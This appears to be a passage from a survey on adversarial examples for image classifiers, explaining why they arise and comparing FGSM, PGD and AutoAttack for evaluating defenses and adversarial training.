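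Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt as an angle from the nearest-centroid classifier, whose boundary lies halfway between the average images of the two classes. In one calculation, the variance of the images is a million times smaller along the direction of tilt than along the other direction. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then brings the typical image about six times closer to the boundary but changes the label of only 0.2 percent of the images. Some tilt can improve accuracy. Tanay and Griffin regard any tilt beyond that of the most accurate classifier as overfitting, and in their experiments with linear classifiers, stronger regularization reduced it.

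The mathematics of the tilting account covers only linear classifiers, and its application to deep networks is an analogy. The account is also consistent with the mechanism of FGSM, because the score u + 10v is linear and the signed step against it is exact. Tilting offers a reason why some linear classifiers are fragile and others are not, which the number of dimensions alone does not explain.

### Features that people cannot see

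Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the fragile directions contain patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label. A network that learns these patterns becomes more accurate, but an attacker can reverse them with a small perturbation. The tilting explanation instead treats the fragile directions as nearly empty of information.

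Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the main experiment on CIFAR-10. They used PGD to push training images toward randomly chosen classes and relabeled each image with its new class, so most of the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images classified 62.0 percent of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10 percent. In a harder version, the new label was always the class listed after the original one, so no label matched what the image visibly showed. Accuracy was still 33.4 percent. The online journal *Distill* had published replies to the original study. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that even initially skeptical groups replicated the study's findings.

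If different networks learn the same hidden patterns, they will make the same mistakes when an attacker alters those patterns. The agreement between models that Goodfellow and colleagues reported is therefore not specific evidence for linearity.

Some adversarial examples don't use shared patterns at all. To find them, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and recorded how much the perturbation changed the copies' average output. They compared this change with the typical difference between natural images of the two classes. If it was less than a tenth as large, the perturbation had mostly exploited a flaw in one particular network. For PGD attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the share of successful adversarial examples below this threshold fell quickly with ε, given here on the 0-to-1 scale:

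| ε | Share specific to one network |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

The network-specific examples lay in sharply curved parts of the loss. When Crawford and colleagues deliberately created such examples, random flips, crops, rotations and color changes restored the original label about 86 percent of the time. This suggests that the smallest successful perturbations often depend on the curvature of one network's loss, while larger ones often depend on what many networks have learned. The method assumes that copies of a network learn the same patterns, but Crawford and colleagues say this may not hold for every architecture.

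In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) investigate superposition as a possible cause of adversarial examples. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. An attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with a target, and the small effects add up, much as they do across pixels in a signed step. In toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, attacks generally became more effective as superposition increased, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only how adversarial training affected superposition, which they had to measure indirectly.

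### Far from the training data

Linear scores keep growing as an input moves away from the training images, so a nearly linear network should be confident even about meaningless inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues gave random noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST. It assigned some digit a probability above one half for 98.35 percent of the noise images, while an RBF network did so for none.

Salvatore and colleagues base their own explanation of adversarial examples on such inputs. They started from noise images, changed each one until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9, and estimated how many dimensions the resulting images spread over. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of one class. They argue that a region with this many dimensions passes close to almost any image, whatever the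 image shows. Across 18 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although it was still about 250 for the most robust ones. The method itself produces part of this correlation, because noise images already spread over all 3,072 dimensions and the estimate will therefore be high if a small change is enough to reach 0.9. Salvatore and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist.

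Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, used FGSM to estimate the size of a network's decision boundary. They drew random points from a region of image space and measured the share that had an FGSM example within a small ε. The volume of a thin layer around a surface is nearly proportional to the surface's area, so this share indicates the boundary's size. In convolutional networks, smaller boundaries went with higher accuracy. FGSM can fail, however, where a network is highly confident far from the data.

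FGSM was much less effective at finding the boundary from points away from the training images. In networks trained long past their best test loss, the gradient at points far from the boundary was increasingly likely to be tiny, and the computer often rounded it to zero, as happened with the ballot classifiers. Each failed search counts as a point with no boundary nearby, so vanishing gradients make the boundary look smaller than it is and may make an overtrained network look too simple. Burfitt and colleagues therefore added measurements taken only in small neighborhoods around the training images and around boundary points between classes. They recommend a different attack for the rest of image space.

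## Attack comparisons: how far FGSM overstates robustness

FGSM is very effective against networks that have no defense. Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results for three of them:

| Network | Test images | ε and input scale | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25, pixels from 0 to 1 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25, pixels from 0 to 1 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
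| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1, preprocessed inputs with a standard deviation of about 0.5 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that an ε of 0.25 is fair for MNIST because each pixel is in effect either ink or blank, so a classifier should tolerate fairly large changes. Its ε of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the pixel values.

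These error rates are poor evidence of how well FGSM measures the robustness of a defended network. The MNIST maxout network still classified 10.6 percent of the altered digits correctly, so FGSM could have overstated its robust accuracy by at most 10.6 points. If a defended network keeps 60 percent accuracy under FGSM, the overstatement could be as much as 60 points, and a network that keeps only 50 percent could be more robust. A defense may also alter the gradient that FGSM depends on. Mądry and colleagues found that even enlarging an undefended network raised its accuracy under one-step attacks.

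### Projected gradient descent

To find out how much FGSM misses, researchers compare it with a stronger attack on the same network. The usual choice is PGD, which repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π returns the image to the allowed region. Under a max-norm limit the attack runs as follows.

1. Start: begin at the original image or at a random point within ε of it.
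2. Gradient: compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Step: move every pixel by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Projection: if a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, pull it back to that limit. Clip it to the valid pixel range as well.
5. Repetition: go back to the gradient calculation, for a fixed number of steps.
6. Restarts: run the whole procedure again from other random points, and count a success if any run finds a misclassified image.

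FGSM is PGD with one step, no random start and α equal to ε. Taking more steps helps because PGD recomputes the gradient at each one, so the change to a pixel can reverse direction where the loss is curved. In the earlier example of a curved margin, a single step of 0.4 jumped over the misclassified images, but two steps of 0.1 in the same direction land on one.

Mądry and colleagues trained one network on PGD examples from MNIST and another on PGD examples from CIFAR-10, then attacked both with FGSM and PGD. The PGD step size was 0.01 for MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 2 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

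| Attack | Accuracy on MNIST (ε = 0.3, scale 0 to 1) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (ε = 8, scale 0 to 255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Shorter PGD | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Longer PGD | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

FGSM overstated robust accuracy by at least 6.3 percentage points on MNIST and 10.3 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, FGSM caused errors on 4.4 percent of the digits and the longest PGD attack on 10.7 percent, so FGSM's single step missed more than half of the vulnerable images.

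PGD could also be missing adversarial examples. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Later attacks on networks from their study supported this, lowering accuracy only to 88.5 percent on MNIST and 44.0 percent on CIFAR-10.

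The gap between FGSM and PGD depends on ε. When ε is small, the loss is often close to linear throughout the allowed region, and Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM then produces examples similar to those from PGD. An ε of 0.3 on MNIST is large, so this similarity may not hold there.

### Gradient masking

The networks in that comparison had useful gradients. FGSM can be wrong by much more when gradient masking deprives it of them. Masking can arise by accident, as in the ballot classifiers, or a network can learn it during training. It can also follow directly from the design of a defense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this last case "obfuscated gradients" and describe three causes:

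- Shattered gradients: the defense includes an operation with no useful derivative, or one that is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients: the defense makes random changes to the image or the network, so the gradient from one run may be wrong for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients: the defense processes the image through many repeated computations, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control on its way back to the pixels.

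If a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and FGSM returns the original image. This doesn't make the network robust, because a change of 0.05 or slightly more can still move a pixel to the next rounded value. Taking more gradient steps, as PGD does, doesn't help because the gradients are still zero.

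Athalye and colleagues devised a way around each cause. For shattered gradients, they run the defense normally on the forward pass but replace the operation that shatters the gradient with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, a technique they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If the defense changes the image only slightly, the approximation can be the identity function. In the rounding example, the attacker classifies the rounded image, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original pixels. For random defenses, they average the gradient over many random draws. When a defense runs a long optimization to clean the image, they search over a different set of variables, chosen so that the attack doesn't have to differentiate through the optimization.

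### Defenses that failed under stronger attacks

Between 2018 and 2020, three studies used stronger attacks to re-test many published defenses. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the network, but without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0 and 9 percent, and lowered the seventh to 55 percent. These figures leave out the adversarial training that some of the proposals also included. The two defenses without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One, the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε at 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale.

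Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). They re-created the original tests of five defenses and applied attacks suited to each one. One of their attacks, SPSA, does not need gradients. It moves every pixel a small distance up or down at random, then moves every pixel the opposite way, and compares the network's margin at the two points. Averaging many such comparisons estimates which way to change each pixel. Because the two points are a measurable distance apart, SPSA can work where the exact gradient is zero or misleading.

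| Defense | Images and ε (scale 0 to 255) | Accuracy in the original type of test | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which moves images toward the training data | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | 10% |
| A denoising network | ImageNet, 2 | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | 36% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10, 8 | 47% | 47% |

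PixelDefend is the clearest case of a defense that looked strong under FGSM. The strongest attack in its original evaluation used FGSM images made for the undefended network, and 75 percent accuracy against them overstated its robustness by at least 65 points. That test was weak both because FGSM takes a single step and because the attack ignored the defense. The denoising network's test was weak only because it ignored the defense. Its designers used images made for the undefended network, although the denoiser and the classifier together form one differentiable network. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the whole system, accuracy fell to zero. The same denoiser had won a competition against more than 100 attacks by opponents who did not know which defense they faced.

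The network adversarially trained with PGD held up again, keeping 51 percent accuracy against SPSA. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2 percent of the images, so PGD's estimate of the network's robustness was probably close to correct.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* reported the largest of the three re-evaluations. Croce and Hein wanted a test that nobody had to adjust for each new defense, so they combined four attacks under the name AutoAttack:

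- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss: a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If the loss has stopped improving or too few steps have raised it, the attack halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far.
- Auto-PGD with the rescaled margin described earlier: the same search, aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
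- FAB: a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.
- Square Attack: a random search that uses only the network's scores.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts toward robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original publication for 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in 8. One MNIST network fell from a reported 64.25 percent to zero. In the only exception, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an attack that used far more computation, with 180 restarts. In nine further tests, on randomized defenses, accuracy was lower than reported every time, by more than 10 points in seven.

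Using a variety of attacks was important because measured accuracy depended on the loss. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 89.48 percent under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but zero with the rescaled margin loss. Averaged over 43 networks, changing the loss in Auto-PGD lowered measured accuracy from 54.0 to 48.5 percent, while replacing the best fixed-step PGD with Auto-PGD lowered it by less than a percentage point under cross-entropy. FGSM can also use a margin loss with no extra computation, but it still takes only one step.

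The falls in these three studies show that a gradient attack can overstate robustness by at least that much. They don't directly measure FGSM's error, because many of the defenses had already survived multi-step attacks. But FGSM uses the same gradients as PGD and has no way to correct a bad one.

### Current benchmarks

AutoAttack is now the standard test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the tool behind the field's reference benchmark, a public leaderboard that *RobustBench* (2020) introduced. FGSM accuracy does not count toward the leaderboard's rankings. Accuracy under PGD is still a common measure, but it is particularly sensitive to the attack's settings (*Geometry Is Not Robustness*, 2026), and a leaderboard needs one fixed procedure.

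Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the best max-norm results on RobustBench, with ε on the 0-to-1 scale:

| Test images | ε | Best robust accuracy | The same network's accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

All three networks use MeanSparse, a method from 2024, and the newest entry on the leaderboard dates from the same year. The best CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 had a robust accuracy of 59.53 percent, so robustness has improved under a demanding test. These figures are still upper bounds, because a stronger attack could lower them. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum requirement for new defenses.

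A comparison from 2026 shows how FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack differ on current defenses. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, started from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD examples and added eight different modules to it, one at a time. The modules adjust the network's internal signals to make it more robust. CAS and CIFS suppress certain channels, and A3, their own proposal, rescales them. Four of the nine networks illustrate the pattern:

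| Network | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 56.96% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| CAS | 56.81% | 50.02% | 43.40% |
| CIFS | 57.34% | 51.30% | 43.65% |
| A3 | 62.43% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

Accuracy was 11 to 15 points higher under FGSM than under AutoAttack for all nine networks. FGSM also produced one wrong ranking. The network with CIFS was slightly more accurate than the network with no module under FGSM, but less accurate under AutoAttack.

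PGD did worse than FGSM on this point. It wrongly favored both CAS and CIFS, and it showed a gain of 9.5 points for A3, compared with 5.5 under FGSM and 3.0 under AutoAttack. Over the nine networks, the rank correlation with AutoAttack is 0.90 for FGSM and only 0.32 for PGD, possibly because all these networks trained on PGD examples and some modules helped them resist that attack in particular. With only nine networks, many of them within a point of each other, this is weak evidence that FGSM ranks defenses well, but better evidence that a multi-step attack isn't necessarily reliable.

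Defenses with masked gradients continue to appear. *Keep It Real* (2025) studied defenses that pass each image through a learned compression program before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used gradients computed through the compressor, but its accuracy collapsed under BPDA and under black-box attacks, which don't use the defended network's gradients.

Running AutoAttack does not rule out a mistake either, because a single bug can make every attack run through the same code fail. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that fixing one line of code breaks Sabre, a defense that had been evaluated with attacks including FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack.

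### Checks that compare attacks

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) as a guide to testing defenses because "most papers that propose defenses are quickly shown to be incorrect". The guide and the earlier study by Athalye and colleagues recommend comparing several attacks on the same network, since some patterns in the results suggest that the attacks are failing. FGSM is useful in these comparisons even though the accuracy measured under FGSM alone is unreliable.

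FGSM should not find more errors than PGD, because an iterative attack could always try the FGSM image first and keep it if the network misclassifies it. Auto-PGD nearly does this. If it starts at the original image, its first step of 2ε, cut back to the limit of ε, produces exactly the FGSM image. When FGSM does find more errors than PGD, the iterative search has probably become stuck. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, FGSM with ε at 255/255 reduced one ballot classifier to zero accuracy, but PGD, Auto-PGD and a third iterative attack did not.

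Critics used the same check against Sabre. The reply was that iterative attacks would do better than single-step ones if they stopped perturbing an image once the network misclassified it. Continuing past that point is a flaw in the attack, which should have kept every misclassified image it found.

The check applies only when both attacks use the tested network's own gradients. Mądry and colleagues also attacked their CIFAR-10 network with images made for a copy trained only on unaltered images. Accuracy was 85.6 percent under FGSM and 86.0 percent under PGD, possibly because PGD fits its perturbations too closely to the copy.

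**Accuracy should fall toward zero as ε grows.** With ε at 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray. The network must give these identical images the same label, so it can classify only one class correctly. With ε at 1, true robust accuracy is zero, as it was for the ballot classifiers. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier study that had tested only with FGSM and reported 70 percent accuracy at an ε of 0.7.

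FGSM is a poor attack for this check because its step can overshoot, as in the curved example. If accuracy under PGD also stays well above zero, gradient masking is a more likely explanation.

**Transferred and gradient-free attacks should not beat gradient attacks.** An attacker with full access to a network can use the gradient as well as everything available to an attacker without access. If images made for another network, or a search such as SPSA, cause more errors than PGD, the gradients are probably misleading. Random sampling is an even simpler check. If PGD finds no adversarial example near an image, 100,000 random perturbations of the same size should not find one either. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing system, compares white-box with black-box results before its main evaluation and uses a difference of 0.15 as its threshold.

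*Fluently Lying* (2026) used this check to argue that an object detector's unusual behavior under attack was genuine. Adversarial images transferred from another network had almost no effect on the detector, while attacks using its own gradients had a strong effect. Masking usually produces the opposite pattern. This is reasonable evidence that the gradients carry information, but it doesn't show that the attack found the worst perturbation. A transferred attack can also fail because the other network is too different from the detector.

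A failed check means that the attack is weak, but the network may still be robust. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had 95.6 percent accuracy under FGSM and 95.4 percent under FGSM images made for a network with a different architecture. The transferred images lowered accuracy slightly more, which is a warning sign. FGSM did miss many adversarial examples, but the network still had 89.3 percent accuracy under PGD.

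An even clearer case in Croce and Hein's results is an MNIST network with a mathematical guarantee that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32 percent, with ε at 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. The better version of Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 94.88 percent, while the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 93.97 percent. The gradient attacks failed the check, but they overestimated robust accuracy by less than two points.

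### When FGSM is a good first check

The reason to start with FGSM is that it needs only one forward and backward pass, although *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) warns that resistance to FGSM is only partial evidence of robustness. PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts needs 2,000 such passes for each image that withstands the attack. AutoAttack, in its published form, can need about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further evaluations. The difference matters when a researcher wants to test a network after every training epoch or compare hundreds of networks.

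The saving in computation over a basic PGD attack is smaller. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that PGD with fixed signed steps often returns to an image it has already visited and then repeats the same cycle, so the program can stop there without changing the result. The study also found that Auto-PGD often does no better than PGD with a fixed step size, contrary to the comparisons by Croce and Hein.

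If FGSM lowers accuracy to 5 percent, no stronger attack is needed to show that the network is not robust. If FGSM fails to lower accuracy much, the result is better evidence of robustness when ε is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear and PGD gives almost the same accuracy on a sample of the same images.

A weak attack can also be useful for comparing networks when a strong one defeats nearly all of them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of many properties of image classifiers, chose a combination of FGSM and PGD over AutoAttack because AutoAttack reduced nearly all networks without adversarial training to less than 10 percent accuracy. The weaker combination can still distinguish between these networks, but it measures how much effort an attacker needs, since almost none of them are robust to AutoAttack.

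FGSM is least suitable for testing networks trained on FGSM examples. These networks can learn to resist the single step while remaining vulnerable to PGD, so their accuracy under FGSM may be higher than that of a more robust network.

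## Training experiments: networks that learn to pass the FGSM test

Goodfellow and colleagues designed FGSM with adversarial training in mind. But a network can lower its loss on FGSM examples either by becoming robust or by changing so that a single signed step no longer reveals its errors. Experiments have produced both outcomes, sometimes in the same training run.

### The mixed objective

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on each image and its FGSM version together, by minimizing

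α · J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)), y)

They set α to 0.5 as a first guess and did not tune it because it worked well enough. Training recomputes the perturbation at every update but treats it as fixed while adjusting the weights, because the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere. Each update therefore lowers the loss at one corner of the allowed region without accounting for how the next attack will differ.

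Adversarial training improved accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits. It reduced the test error of a maxout network with dropout, which switches off random units during training, from 0.94 to 0.84 percent. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, overfitted slightly without adversarial training and had an error rate of 1.14 percent. With it, its error averaged 0.782 percent over five runs, about the same as the best earlier result for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged.

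The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, although the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4 percent. For comparison, Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on random noise with the same max norm. Training with ε randomly added or subtracted at every pixel gave an FGSM error rate of 86.2 percent, and training with each pixel's change drawn uniformly between −ε and ε gave 90.4 percent. Random changes mostly cancel, so noisy images are hardly more difficult to classify than the originals.

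FGSM images made for the original network fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than images made with its own gradient. This hinted at a problem, because an attack with full access to a network should not do worse than a transferred one (see the checks in the previous section).

### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) extended adversarial training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, in batches of 32 images, half of them adversarial. They drew a new ε of up to 16 (on the 0-to-255 scale) for each adversarial image, because networks trained with one fixed ε resisted only perturbations of that size.

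A network trained on FGSM images was more accurate on test images attacked with FGSM than on the originals. This did not happen with a related attack that takes one signed step toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

| Attack used in training and testing | Unaltered images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
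| One step toward the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

An attack that raises accuracy by 12 points is giving the network information about the correct label. FGSM computes its perturbation from that label, and Kurakin and colleagues believe that the network learns to recognize the perturbation. If the perturbations for cats share a faint pattern across thousands of pixels, and those for dogs share a different one, a network can identify the class from the pattern even when it cannot recognize the animal. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking, and they count an image's label as leaked if the network classifies the image correctly when the perturbation is computed from the true label but misclassifies it when the perturbation is computed without it.

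The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their perturbations are more varied. The adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014 leaked labels too, but on at most 79 of 10,000 examples, too few for anyone to notice.

Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label with the network's own prediction for testing, but this works poorly in training. In a shorter comparison, a network trained that way had 40.0 percent accuracy under FGSM with ε at 16, barely better than the 36.7 percent of a network without adversarial training. A network trained with steps toward the least likely class had 72.2 percent accuracy, so for training they recommend that method or steps toward a random class.

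Removing the leak did not make the network robust. The network trained on single steps toward the least likely class had 73.9 percent accuracy against that attack with ε at 16. Its accuracy fell to 1.5 percent when the attack took many small steps toward the same class, compared with 0.7 percent for a network without adversarial training.

Using true labels may not be the only cause of such results. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports higher accuracy on perturbed images than on clean ones even when the attack does not use true labels. It proposes that single-step training can make the gradients of original and perturbed images point in slightly opposite directions at small ε, so a step meant to raise the loss lowers it.

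### A curved loss that hides adversarial examples

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues argued in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that single-step training has a "degenerate" solution. A flexible enough network can learn a loss that curves sharply near each training image, so that the gradient there points toward a harmless perturbation. Its training loss is then as low as a robust network's, but adversarial examples remain elsewhere in the allowed region.

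They found signs of this in the ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues, which had trained on steps toward the least likely class, so its training examples were built without the true label. This single step achieved 19 percent of the loss of an iterative attack on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7 percent on the adversarially trained version. The single-step and iterative perturbations also became less similar in direction, with their average cosine falling from 0.13 to 0.02. The adversarially trained network's gradients were longer on average than the ordinary network's, whereas those of the ballot classifiers had vanished.

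Tramèr and colleagues then compared several attacks, all targeting the least likely class, with ε at 16/256 on the 0-to-1 scale. One was a new single-step attack. It first moves every pixel up or down at random by half of ε, to escape the curved area around the image, and then uses the other half for a signed gradient step.

| Attack | Error rate, ordinary Inception v3 | Error rate, adversarially trained Inception v3 | Error rate, adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 |
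|---|---|---|---|
| One step, using the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| One step, transferred from the most effective other network | 43.8% | 36.3% | 31.0% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 41.6% |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 22.0 percent of unaltered images, so a single step with its own gradient added less than 5 points to the error rate. Transferred images raised it more, and the random step raised it to 64.8 percent. The random step was also more effective than an extra gradient step on this network, which means the gradient at the original image was less useful than a random direction.

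The single-step images made with this network also fooled an ordinary Inception v4 less often, 31.1 percent of the time compared with 39.2 percent for images made with the ordinary Inception v3. Training had therefore weakened the attack as well as changing how the network responded to it.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed making some of the training examples with other, fixed networks, whose gradients the new network cannot influence. In one version, the worst error rate over a wider set of transferred attacks fell from 40.8 to 33.4 percent. But the error rate under a single-step attack using the network's own gradient rose from 26.6 to 43.3 percent, so the network that did better on that test was weaker against transferred attacks. Neither network was robust to iterative attacks with full access to the network.

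### Catastrophic overfitting

After these results, most researchers regarded FGSM training as ineffective. Wong, Rice and Kolter revived it with a small change in *Fast is better than free* (2020). Their attack starts at a random point within ε of the original image, rather than at the image itself, then takes one signed step of size α and clips the total change to ε. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs (passes through the training images), using only the perturbed images, with ε at 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. They tested the network with 50-step PGD and 10 restarts.

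| Training attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 minutes |
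| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 minutes |

The networks with zero accuracy had been fairly robust earlier in training but lost their robustness within a couple of epochs. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Stopping training just before the collapse preserved some robustness, but with plain FGSM training the network's accuracy was 38.86 percent under PGD and only 71.14 percent on unaltered images.

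In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a similar network through its collapse, around epoch 23. They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within ε of it. Gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is linear in that region and close to 0 if the gradients are unrelated.

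| Measure on test images | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Until the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5 percent higher than under FGSM, so FGSM approximated the stronger attack well. Then, within an epoch, FGSM became useless as an approximation, while accuracy against FGSM doubled.

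To look for a mechanism, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, a type known to amplify fine-grained noise. With this filter, a tiny random change to the image switched many ReLU units on, which changed the gradient completely. Setting the filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

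### How random starts work and where they fail

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts help by making the training examples more diverse. Plain FGSM changes almost every pixel by exactly ε, so the network might learn to resist only changes of that size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training on PGD examples after setting every pixel's change to −ε or ε. Accuracy under PGD was 50.64 percent, compared with 50.48 percent for ordinary PGD training, so the network did not need smaller changes in its training examples.

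They proposed instead that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. The random change and the signed step partly cancel at many pixels, and the average squared Euclidean length over d input values is

d · (ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

For the recommended α of 1.25ε, the typical change is about 0.89ε per pixel, or 7/255 when ε is 8/255. The linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over this shorter distance. If α is 2ε, every pixel ends up at −ε or ε and the perturbation is as long as in plain FGSM, which is consistent with the collapse that Wong and colleagues saw with a step of 16/255. To test this directly, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with plain FGSM and a step of 7/255. Accuracy under PGD was 45.35 percent, almost the same as the 45.60 percent with a random start.

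Shortening the perturbation raises the ε at which training fails but does not prevent the failure. On CIFAR-10, training with random starts worked up to an ε of 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was zero at 10/255. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it was zero at 8/255. On ImageNet, random starts seemed to reduce robustness. With ε at 6/255, a network trained with them had 0.1 percent accuracy under PGD, while one trained with plain FGSM had 20.6 percent. However, Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat this experiment with several random seeds.

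### Gradient alignment as a training target

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to 1 minus the gradient alignment. The penalty discourages curvature in the loss near the training images, so the single step remains informative. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD for networks trained and tested at the same ε.

| Training method | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
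|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of the network trained with GradAlign at 8/255 fell to 44.54 percent, a drop similar to those of other adversarially trained networks. GradAlign therefore did not just make adversarial examples harder for PGD to find.

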